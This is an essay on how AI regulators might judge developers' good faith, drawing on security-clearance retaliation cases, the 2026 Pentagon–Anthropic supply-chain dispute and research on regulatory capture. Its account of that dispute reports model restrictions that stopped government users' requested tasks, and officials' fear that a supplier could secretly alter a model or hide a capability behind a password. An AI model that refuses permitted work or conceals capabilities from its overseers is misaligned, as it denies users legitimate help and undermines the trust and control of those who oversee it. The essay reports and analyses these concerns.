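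The difference between merits and methods became very important in 2025. That February, President Trump ordered intelligence agencies to suspend the clearances of Covington & Burling lawyers who had helped Jack Smith, the prosecutor who had charged him in two criminal cases (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He then issued orders against other law firms associated with his political rivals. According to the States United Democracy Center's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the orders sought to remove lawyers' clearances, restrict their access to federal buildings and cancel government contracts.

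Nine firms made deals with the administration that included nearly $1 billion in free legal services, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead, and each won in the district court in May or June 2025.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents government whistleblowers, brought a similar case alone. One of his clients had made the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid, Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and others, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). The government acknowledged in court that the agencies obeyed without assessing Zaid individually.

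In December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ordered the government not to enforce the President's memorandum against Zaid while the case continued. He explained in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) that he could hear the case because no one had made a prediction for him to review. He found that the government had probably retaliated against Zaid for representing its critics. He also found that it had probably denied Zaid due process by damaging his reputation and career without any procedure, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*.

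This protects Zaid less than it might seem. The government agreed to restore his clearance but left open the possibility that agencies would try to revoke it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*. If an adjudicator produced a plausible file about his finances or foreign contacts, a court might have to accept the result even if the old grudge had prompted the review. Still, a procedure makes retaliation harder because someone has to write down reasons and trained staff have to go along with them, and any of those people might refuse or later testify.

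### Where the appeals stand

The government appealed all five rulings. In March 2026 it told the D.C. Circuit it would drop the law-firm appeals, then changed its mind, and the court let it continue. Three judges heard the firms' cases on 14 May. Paul Clement, for the firms, argued that the President had sidestepped the careful 13-step analysis the executive branch normally conducts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* (2026).

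The government's lawyer replied that courts could not review the President's reason for revoking a clearance, even if it was race, religion or the person's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe (Foretek 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*). This position is startling, but it does not go far beyond the *Lee* decision, which already prevents courts from hearing many claims of discrimination. Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee, doubted whether precedent let the court settle the dispute over clearances, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*. The firms could therefore keep their access to federal buildings but lose their lawyers' clearances.

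Bloomberg Government expected a decision in Zaid's case within weeks of the May hearing, but the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late July. In August, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said he would sue the administration to recover his own clearance, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration to restore his* (2026).

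### What an AI regulator could borrow

A clearance gives someone access to the government's secrets, whereas a frontier developer mostly works with its own models, staff and money. The rule that any doubt is resolved against the applicant is therefore a poor fit for licensing developers. If officials were 90% confident that each of eight developers was candid, they would still have some doubt about every one, and the rule could lead them to close the whole industry. In practice they would probably excuse the companies they liked.

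The same rule would be reasonable for access that the government has no duty to give, such as classified warnings about foreign hackers. It might also suit employees who can copy a frontier model's weights, if it covered only a few jobs and anyone refused a clearance could do other work at the company. Even then, officials could abuse the power by refusing clearances to staff at a company they disliked.

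Regulators should not copy the near-immunity from review that clearance decisions have. The Supreme Court's argument in *Egan* depended on the President's authority over secrets and on nobody having a right to see them. Neither applies to a developer's ordinary business. But courts can defer to officials on national security in other settings. A divided D.C. Circuit panel did so in September 2026 when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic's models from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. The *Lee* decision left room for Congress to restrict officials' discretion. A law on AI could therefore specify what officials may consider about a developer and let a judge, with access to any secret evidence, review their conclusion.

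Published criteria, individual assessment, written reasons and a right to reply would transfer well to AI oversight. They would force officials to say whether they distrusted A because of its past concealment or because of something its chief executive said on television. Publishing decisions anonymously would be harder to copy, since anyone in the industry could guess which of eight companies a decision described. Instead, the regulator could name the company and leave out the technical secrets.

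The treatment of foreign owners may be the most useful model, because it can reduce a risk without settling whether anyone is honest. If a regulator doubted A's incident reports, it could require A to have them written by an officer who had full access to the logs and whom the managers could not dismiss without the regulator's consent. Managers who wanted to hide another incident would then need that officer's help.

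## Favouritism and retaliation: two US decisions about Anthropic in 2026

In his orders against law firms, President Trump targeted lawyers who had worked for his opponents by using the power to withdraw security clearances. If the law let officials weigh an AI developer's good faith, they could use that discretion in the same way, or to reward a company that had helped them with something else.

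The objection is that good faith has no firm test, so officials can reach either conclusion from the same facts. Officials also want things other than safety, and because courts tend to defer to them, they can act on those other aims with little risk of being overruled. Companies will notice this and put their effort into pleasing officials, or avoiding their anger, instead of reducing risk.

The claim about tests is partly right. Emails can show whether Developer A's managers hid an incident, but not whether A has become an honest company since then. One official might call its lawyers careful while another calls them evasive, and neither could prove the other wrong.

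An official's other aims need not be corrupt. A minister might want a new data centre in a poor region, or might want to avoid controversy in the month before an election. An official who needs B's model for the army has a reason to believe B's claims about its safety. Courts would not always uphold decisions made for such reasons, because the near-immunity from review that security clearance decisions have had since *Egan* does not cover everything officials do. But a developer that wins in court after a year may already have lost its customers.

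The last step depends on what officials can see. Suppose, using invented figures, that an adverse judgement would cost a developer $1 billion, and the developer thinks it has a 60% chance of avoiding one. Spending $20 million on better containment might raise that chance to only 65%, because officials can't easily observe the improvement. Spending the same amount on hiring former officials and supporting officials' favourite projects might raise it to 80%. The containment would be worth $50 million to the company, and the hiring and support $200 million. The ranking would reverse if officials could test the containment and had to ignore everything else.

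Favouritism is harder to expose than retaliation. A company that officials retaliate against has a reason to sue, but one they treat leniently keeps quiet, and its rivals seldom see the records. Both 2026 decisions imposed burdens on Anthropic, so they are better evidence about retaliation than about favouritism.

### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could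 not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

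On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He also accused Anthropic of "duplicity", although it had told him openly what it would not accept and so had disagreed with the government in good faith, in the sense used earlier.

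Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the formal risk assessment afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers manipulation by "any person". *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit reviews designations under the 2018 act, and that court generally cannot be the first to hear the company's other claims.

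### The government's case

The government's best argument holds even if Anthropic means well. A commander who plans an operation around an AI model needs the model to work whenever the law allows its use. If it refuses a task because its maker trained it to be cautious, soldiers could die. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail.

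Some evidence supported this worry. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to solve the problem. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to one of their limits, but only if the Pentagon called the company in real time to ask, which would have made commanders wait for a supplier's answer.

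The Pentagon's other example was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

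Cancelling Anthropic's contract would not have removed Claude from military systems, because other suppliers build it into their products. The government argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not adequately address this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute was the only outsider to file a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that courts must be able to review national security claims, but thinks they should give more weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

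Anthropic never denied that a buyer with these concerns can buy something else. The question in court was whether the government could also label the company a danger and stop others from dealing with it.

### Judge Lin's finding of retaliation

To prove retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protected what it said, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from saying such things, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same anyway. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic on every part of this test.

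Much of the evidence came from officials' own words. Michael's memo described how the risk from Anthropic had grown during the negotiations from potentially manageable to unacceptable, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record from before the dispute became public. By then, Anthropic had kept the same two restrictions for two years, during which officials cleared it for secret work and praised its product.

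The government also narrowed its technical argument as the case went on. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a battle. He repeated this in a declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It relied instead on the possibility that Anthropic would secretly alter a future version.

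That possibility is serious, because the tests the Pentagon runs before it installs a new version could miss an ability that the supplier had hidden behind a password. But any AI supplier could hide one. Anthropic differed in that officials said they could no longer trust it, and Lin found that their distrust rested mainly on the company's questions and public criticism. At a hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the President, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

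Lin also found serious procedural faults. Before the designation, Anthropic had no chance to explain that it couldn't access a model once the military had installed it. Hegseth asserted that milder measures would not work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead. An AI regulator would have the same conflict of interest if the official who negotiated with a developer over a release also judged its candour.

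Lin struck down the designation under Section 3252 and Hegseth's ban on contractors, and stopped agencies from carrying out the President's order. The government had argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much, because it was still speaking freely and its value had risen. Lin replied that her temporary order had protected the company since March.

### The appeals court's answer

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant. He wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

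On this reading, a supplier manipulates a product if it shapes the product's behaviour in a way that could deny the military a function. Anthropic does that whenever it trains a new version of Claude. Anthropic could not change the version the Pentagon already had, but the military could not rely on models "trapped in amber" and would need newer ones. Katsas also thought Hegseth could end the use of Claude entirely instead of examining how each contractor used it, which would have been slow and expensive.

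Katsas rejected the free-speech claim by separating Anthropic's advocacy from its refusal to sign. Anthropic had supported AI regulation for years, and the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. He also thought the lack of notice did not matter, because an earlier hearing would not have helped. The Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth denied its request for reconsideration on 3 June. This reasoning disadvantages companies, because an official is less likely to change a decision after announcing it to the whole country than when it is only a proposal.

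Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She took "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion and deceit because it appears in a list with verbs such as "sabotage". She warned that if the majority was right, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

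The majority's reading seems too broad, because nearly every software company decides what its product will and won't do. It also complicates the objection to judging good faith. Section 3252 protected Anthropic because officials had to show that it might act as an adversary, and they had no evidence of that. Under the 2018 act, as Katsas read it, they could exclude an entirely honest company. Taking motive out of a law can therefore give officials more power over a company than requiring them to prove bad faith.

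### How far the rulings conflict

The two courts disagree less than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, and it reviewed only the exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin also reviewed a ban covering every federal agency and an order telling private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. A fear of interrupted military operations can't explain either measure. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, for example, has no military role, but it stopped using Claude because of the President's order.

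The courts disagree about why Hegseth made the designation. Katsas attributed it to the rejected contract term. Lin pointed to the government's argument that Anthropic might tamper with Claude regardless of what its contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the supposed danger. Michael's email of 4 March also counts against the official explanation, since an official who feared sabotage by Anthropic would be unlikely to be eager to sign a contract with it. Michael may have thought that a company willing to sign would also be willing to cooperate, but Lin's account still fits the evidence better.

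The two courts differed even more clearly in how much they deferred to officials. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. In September the majority wrote that the President and the Secretary must balance the competing risks. Lin agreed that officials deserved deference on national security but still compared their reasons with their conduct. A developer's protection from retaliation may therefore depend on which law officials choose and which court reviews their decision.

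These rulings concern a customer's judgement of whether a supplier would be reliable in war. The Pentagon complained that Anthropic restricted its model too much, whereas a safety regulator would usually complain that a developer restricted its model too little. Lin's findings are good evidence that senior officials can mistake criticism for untrustworthiness, or pretend to. They don't show how often officials with a narrower job and no contract to negotiate would do the same.

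On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's decision too.

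### The export-control letter

On 12 June 2026, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering its decision, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter about the risk from one of its models. The letter exempted certain listed organisations. The department withdrew it on 30 June.

Export controls usually work through published lists of goods, software and technology that require a licence to export. But the regulations also let the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without publishing a rule. Such an order can affect a company's work at home, because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so companies have few ways to challenge them.

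The argument for this power is mainly about speed. If a developer discovers that its model can hack into power stations, the government can't spend six months consulting on a rule. Hackers might also learn what to look for from a detailed public explanation. And officials who address one company leave the rest of the industry alone, which is an advantage if only that company has such a model.

The letter's quick withdrawal shows why members of Congress have asked for published criteria. Without them, a developer can't know what it must change to have the restriction lifted, and its competitors can't tell whether they will be next. When officials withdraw a letter, outsiders can't tell whether the company fixed the problem, the officials had misunderstood it, or the company gave them something they wanted.

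Nvidia's experience shows how a security restriction can become a subject of negotiation. In April 2025 the government told the chipmaker that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. In July officials assured the company that they would grant licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales, although the payment would not reduce any risk the chip posed to national security.

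A list of exempt organisations gives officials another opportunity for favouritism. A bank that can use a new model to find weaknesses in its software has an advantage over one that can't, so officials who choose between them also affect competition. There may be good reasons to exempt only one, but a published test, such as whether an organisation runs critical infrastructure and can protect the model from theft, would let the excluded bank ask why it had failed.

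The letter does not show that anyone was retaliating against Anthropic. The best way to find out would be to compare Anthropic's model with its rivals' at the time. If another company had an equally capable model with similar safeguards and received no letter, officials would need to explain the difference. If no other model was as dangerous, they had a good reason to single out Anthropic. Either way, the letter concerned what a model could do, so it was not a finding that Anthropic had acted in bad faith. It is evidence that the government can restrict one developer, and lift the restriction within three weeks, without a published standard that would let others judge whether it was right.

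### Fear, courtship and safety work

The designation also frightened people outside Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about working with it, and it estimated that the Pentagon's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or procedure. In another brief, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. Developers need such discussions to find out what their models might do, so this fear could directly increase risk.

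Fear did not stop employees of OpenAI and Google from filing a brief for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Former military leaders and 149 former judges also filed in support. But the employees signed in their personal capacities. Their companies had more to lose, and OpenAI had announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei attributed that contrast to politics, writing that the government disliked Anthropic for supporting AI regulation and for failing to support Trump. OpenAI's deal doesn't prove favouritism, because a customer that drops one supplier has to use another. The deal would be much stronger evidence if the Pentagon had granted OpenAI the same limits it had refused Anthropic. Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", which suggests he thought they were weaker. An investigator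 could settle the point by comparing the two sets of contract terms.

Anthropic's conduct after the designation shows how hard it can be to distinguish safety work from an effort to win the government's favour. Before it offered its Mythos model to anyone outside the company, it briefed senior officials at several agencies. It then gave government partners access and paid for work to secure critical software, at no cost to its national security customers. In April Amodei had friendly talks about Mythos with senior White House officials. A company that cared only about safety might have done all of this, since Mythos was good at finding weaknesses that hackers could exploit, but so might a company that wanted its government business back. Any goodwill Anthropic gained did not prevent the Commerce Department's letter two months later.

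## Regulatory capture, with discretion and without it

A company that depends on officials' good opinion always has a reason to cultivate it, though Anthropic may have done its free security work for the government without any thought of winning favour. If a company wins officials over, this can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees instead of the public. Unlike political favouritism, which begins with what officials want, capture begins with companies' efforts to influence them.

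An official might go easy on Developer B because she hopes to work there. This is capture through material interest, which can also involve gifts, shares or a relative's job. Another official might go easy on B because he has met its engineers every week for two years and now thinks about safety as they do. Or he might accept B's explanation of a strange test result because only B has the tools to check it. Capture through a shared outlook, or through dependence on a company's expertise, needs no corrupt motive, and the official may sincerely deny that he is captured. Banning officials from taking jobs at B would still leave the regulator dependent on B's tools.

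Wills thinks capture is a particular danger in AI supervision because developers pay much more than governments and know much more about the technology.

### Why judgements of good faith are exposed

An inspector who judges a developer's candour relies partly on meetings, where some companies make a better impression than others. Suppose that Developer A, after its concealment came to light, hired former officials who answer every question within an hour, while B relies on overworked engineers who reply late and sound irritated. A will seem more cooperative, although B may be telling the regulator more. If the inspector instead times how long B takes to halt a training job, the result will be the same whether B's staff are charming or rude.

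Such mistakes are hard to find because the judgement is often confidential. When an official decides that a company is candid, the main result may be that the official skips an inspection or doesn't ask a question. Officials can partly protect themselves by giving credit only for candour they have checked against the company's logs, and none for good manners.

### What examiners left out of the record

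The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked for this kind of weakness at the OCC, the regulator of national banks. For *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), GAO interviewed 69 people who supervised large banks, read the documents from three examinations and analysed 3,622 decisions about conflicts of interest.

In two of the three examinations, examiners had proposed findings that would have required the bank to fix problems, but these were left out of the final letters. According to one file, the bank had started to deal with the problem and another regulator planned to look at it. That may have been a good reason to omit the finding, but the auditors could not tell how the team had reached its decision. The OCC also required staff to delete drafts. One final letter was apparently the ninth version, and none of the earlier eight had been kept.

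Of the 69 staff, 67 said they regularly talked to bank officials during examinations, yet none of the three files contained minutes of a meeting. Six said that some senior managers preferred to deal with banks themselves and might not tell the examiners what they had discussed. Some bankers had good reason to press their case, because they could earn bonuses for avoiding formal findings. The OCC assessed its own risk of capture by tracking the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners changed banks on schedule.

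GAO made nine recommendations, including that the OCC keep drafts, record its deliberations, and document important conversations with banks. The OCC rejected five of the nine. It argued that several layers of review already controlled the risk, and that writing up deliberations would leave time for fewer examinations.

The auditors showed that an examiner's file might have looked the same if a bank had captured the examiner. They did not show that any bank had done so, and three examinations cannot represent a whole agency. An AI regulator should expect a worse problem with judgements of good faith, because a decision to trust a developer leaves even less of a record than a decision to drop a finding about loans.

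### Whether the hope of a job makes officials lenient

Between 2015 and 2017, 86 people told the OCC they were leaving for a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or an approach from the bank. When examiners join a bank they recently examined, a colleague is supposed to review their work for signs of bias. The OCC completed 16 such reviews, and one noted a possible ethics violation. Finding only one is just mildly reassuring, because the reviewers read the same incomplete files. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, could not easily tell when to start a review because it did not collect information about where departing staff were going, according to Reg Report's *Report outlines risks of ‘regulatory capture’* (2020).

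Larger studies have produced conflicting findings on how job prospects affect officials. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former bank regulators and found that more of them left for industry when and where enforcement was strict. If officials earned future jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left under those conditions. A likely explanation is that banks facing strict regulators will pay for people who understand the rules. Related research found that state regulators who gave banks harsher ratings also moved to the private sector more often.

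Lucca and colleagues admit that their test is somewhat naive, because a pattern across whole states cannot rule out favours by individual officials. Their explanation also suggests a different bad incentive, since an official who expects to sell knowledge of the rules has a reason to prefer complicated ones.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) found evidence of leniency. Federal officials whose salary reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not lobby their former agency for a year after leaving. Payroll records showed salaries clustering just below the threshold at 33 agencies. The researchers estimate that 49% of staff at these agencies responded to the restriction, giving up about $6,400 in pay on average to avoid it. The Securities and Exchange Commission was exempt until 2013. Once the restriction applied there, the lawyers above the threshold, whose outside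 prospects had just worsened, increased their enforcement work. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the CVs, because the change affected only some of the agency's lawyers.

Patent examiners seem to be lenient too. According to Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied more than a million patent decisions and found that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other firms nearby.

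These results are compatible if companies hire some officials for their skill and others for their goodwill. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that financial firms' shares rose by about 0.6% relative to their industry when the firms announced that they had hired a former regulator, so investors value these hires. But the price rise does not show whether the firms wanted skill or goodwill.

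In AI oversight, strictness may help an official's career in technical inspections and harm it in judgements of good faith, although none of these studies tested that. An inspector who finds a flaw in B's containment shows a skill that developers want to hire, while writing that B's managers cannot be trusted only offends people who might have offered the inspector a job.

### People who move between AI companies and government

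Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' study of California's AI law had 18 writers and advisers, six of whom had changed jobs by the time it came out in November 2026, according to its notes. Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation.

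Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their case for regulating companies instead of models before Ball joined the White House's science office. Ball later worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and then moved to OpenAI.

This doesn't show that Ball took positions to get a job at OpenAI. The paper with Ramakrishnan favoured putting legal duties on a handful of companies, including OpenAI, which would be an odd way to seek a job there. Ball also supports "private governance", in which private bodies rather than a government regulator would oversee developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises this family of proposals, but plenty of people who have never worked for a developer also support private governance, so Ball's support is weak evidence of bias. Better evidence would be a change of position after someone began talking to a future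 employer, or a decision that treated that employer better than its rivals.

Former employees of developers can also make a regulator much more capable, because they know which logs matter and which tests are easy to pass. The OCC generally bars examiners from working on a bank that used to employ them for two years. An AI regulator could copy this rule and lose little, since a former employee of B could still inspect seven of the eight developers.

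### How companies shape rules before anyone applies them

Removing officials' discretion would not remove the danger of capture, because companies can influence a rule while lawmakers are writing it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and civil society. The researchers did not invite anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

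Experts in 15 of the interviews named agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, as an important form of company influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, control of information in nine and the status of industry figures in seven. Donations and gifts came up in only four. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue about technical details, where they know far more than their opponents. On this evidence, AI companies gain more from policymakers' dependence on their knowledge than from donations and gifts.

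Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although this is the most familiar accusation against large developers that ask for regulation. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews took place before California, New York or the EU began enforcing any rules against frontier developers.

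According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. In Europe, companies pressed for the AI Act to include a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher computing threshold. Cédric O, a former senior French official who had criticised the technology industry, helped found the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

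A single change to a threshold can help companies more than a friendly inspector can. If the EU had raised its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, the presumption of systemic risk would not have applied to any model between the two figures, and no official would have had to favour a particular company.

California's legislature met some objections to SB 53 by dropping independent audits from the bill. But a successful objection isn't always capture. Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, the outcome must also harm the public interest, and their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. A legislator could have honestly believed that nobody yet knew how to audit a frontier developer well.

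### Which kind is easier to see and to reverse

Capture is easier to see in a law than in an official's judgement. Anyone can compare successive versions of SB 53, see that the audit requirement was removed and ask who wanted that. American lobbyists must also disclose some of their work. But if companies persuade legislators not to propose a rule at all, there is no earlier version to compare. Companies can also influence the committees that write technical standards, where they have more staff and knowledge than anyone else and few outsiders follow the details.

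A captured official's decisions are easier to reverse than a weak law. A new head of the agency could order a fresh inspection of B tomorrow, whereas a legislature might take years to repair the law, and the companies that benefit from it would resist. But agencies can abandon safeguards just as quickly. In 2013 outside reviewers warned the OCC that its examiners might become too familiar with a bank's managers. The agency later began moving teams out of banks' offices, but in 2017 it gave up the plan as impractical.

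For catastrophic risks, I think visibility matters more. If companies have weakened a rule, critics can see the change and campaign against it, and other governments can take precautions. If B has captured its supervisors, the first public sign may be the disaster. The power to send in a new team is of little use until someone knows it is needed.

### What the safeguards would cost

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* proposes many safeguards, most of them familiar from banking. Some would be much harder to apply in an industry with about eight developers and few independent experts.

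Supervisors would probably get the most for their effort by examining one question at every company at the same time. If they asked all eight developers which logs they had searched, an official who had been gentle with B would have to explain why B's thin answer was acceptable beside seven fuller ones. The study of German banks supports this approach, because comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower exposed a bias that supervisors had missed at individual banks. There are few enough developers that a regulator could include them all. However, a bad habit that every developer shared would look normal in such a comparison.

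Rotation is meant to stop officials from growing too close to a company. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team every five years, but in 2018 its rotation policy covered only 23% of its large-bank staff. Auditors thought rotation was sensible but did not measure whether it made examiners stricter. Five years may also be too long to help. In the sample used by Lucca and colleagues, 36% of the regulators who started around 2008 left within three years, so many would have left before their first rotation. An AI regulator could rotate staff every two years, but if each person needed six months to learn a developer's systems, they would spend a quarter of their time learning. They would also know one developer's secrets when they started overseeing a rival.

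Supervisors could reduce casual contact with a developer's staff by holding interviews and writing reports away from its premises, but they would still need to examine model weights on site.

The most burdensome safeguard may be a cooling-off period of several years before a supervisor can join a supervised company. The law already bars the OCC's senior examiners from taking pay from a bank they recently oversaw for a year after they leave the agency. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that lengthening the separate restriction on lobbying from one year to two would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the supply of recruits by 0.13%. Both effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the restriction by keeping their pay below the threshold at which it applies.

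The effect on AI recruitment would probably be larger. A ban covering all frontier developers would rule out many of the employers who most want a supervisor's skills, and those skills would be out of date after a few years. In the 1930s, a senator proposed barring bank examiners from bank jobs for two years, but he dropped the idea after officials objected that examiners would have nothing to look forward to. According to historical research described by Legal History Blog (2023), the prospect of such jobs had let agencies recruit competent people at low pay.

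A regulator could instead bar departing supervisors only from joining the company they had overseen, and pay them until the bar expired. In the earlier example, 160 supervisors cost $80 million a year. If 32 of them left each year, paying them would add $16 million to that annual cost.

Overlapping agencies make it harder for a company to capture everyone who oversees it. The comparison of state and federal bank examiners by Agarwal and his co-authors is the best evidence that this helps, because the stricter federal ratings showed how lenient the states had been. But the states stayed lenient, so a second opinion is useful only if someone acts on it. Assigning two full teams to every developer would take 320 experts instead of 160. Having a second agency re-examine two randomly chosen developers a year would be much cheaper.

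The list also includes reviews by outside organisations, hiring people with different views, and appointing a devil's advocate. These measures require few resources, but there is little evidence that they work, and many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that specific measures could do much about a shared outlook. A devil's advocate might help most with judgements of good faith. Before the regulator relaxed its inspections of B, one official would have to write the strongest case that B was hiding something, and colleagues would have to answer it in writing.

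That exchange would be useful to a later reviewer only if the regulator kept it. The same is true of notes from meetings with developers, which take much less work with AI transcription than they did when the OCC objected to the effort. Developers might speak less freely if someone were taking notes. The regulator would then lose some early warnings, but it would have a record of what developers had told it when it decided to trust them.

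## Ways to limit what a judgement of good faith can decide

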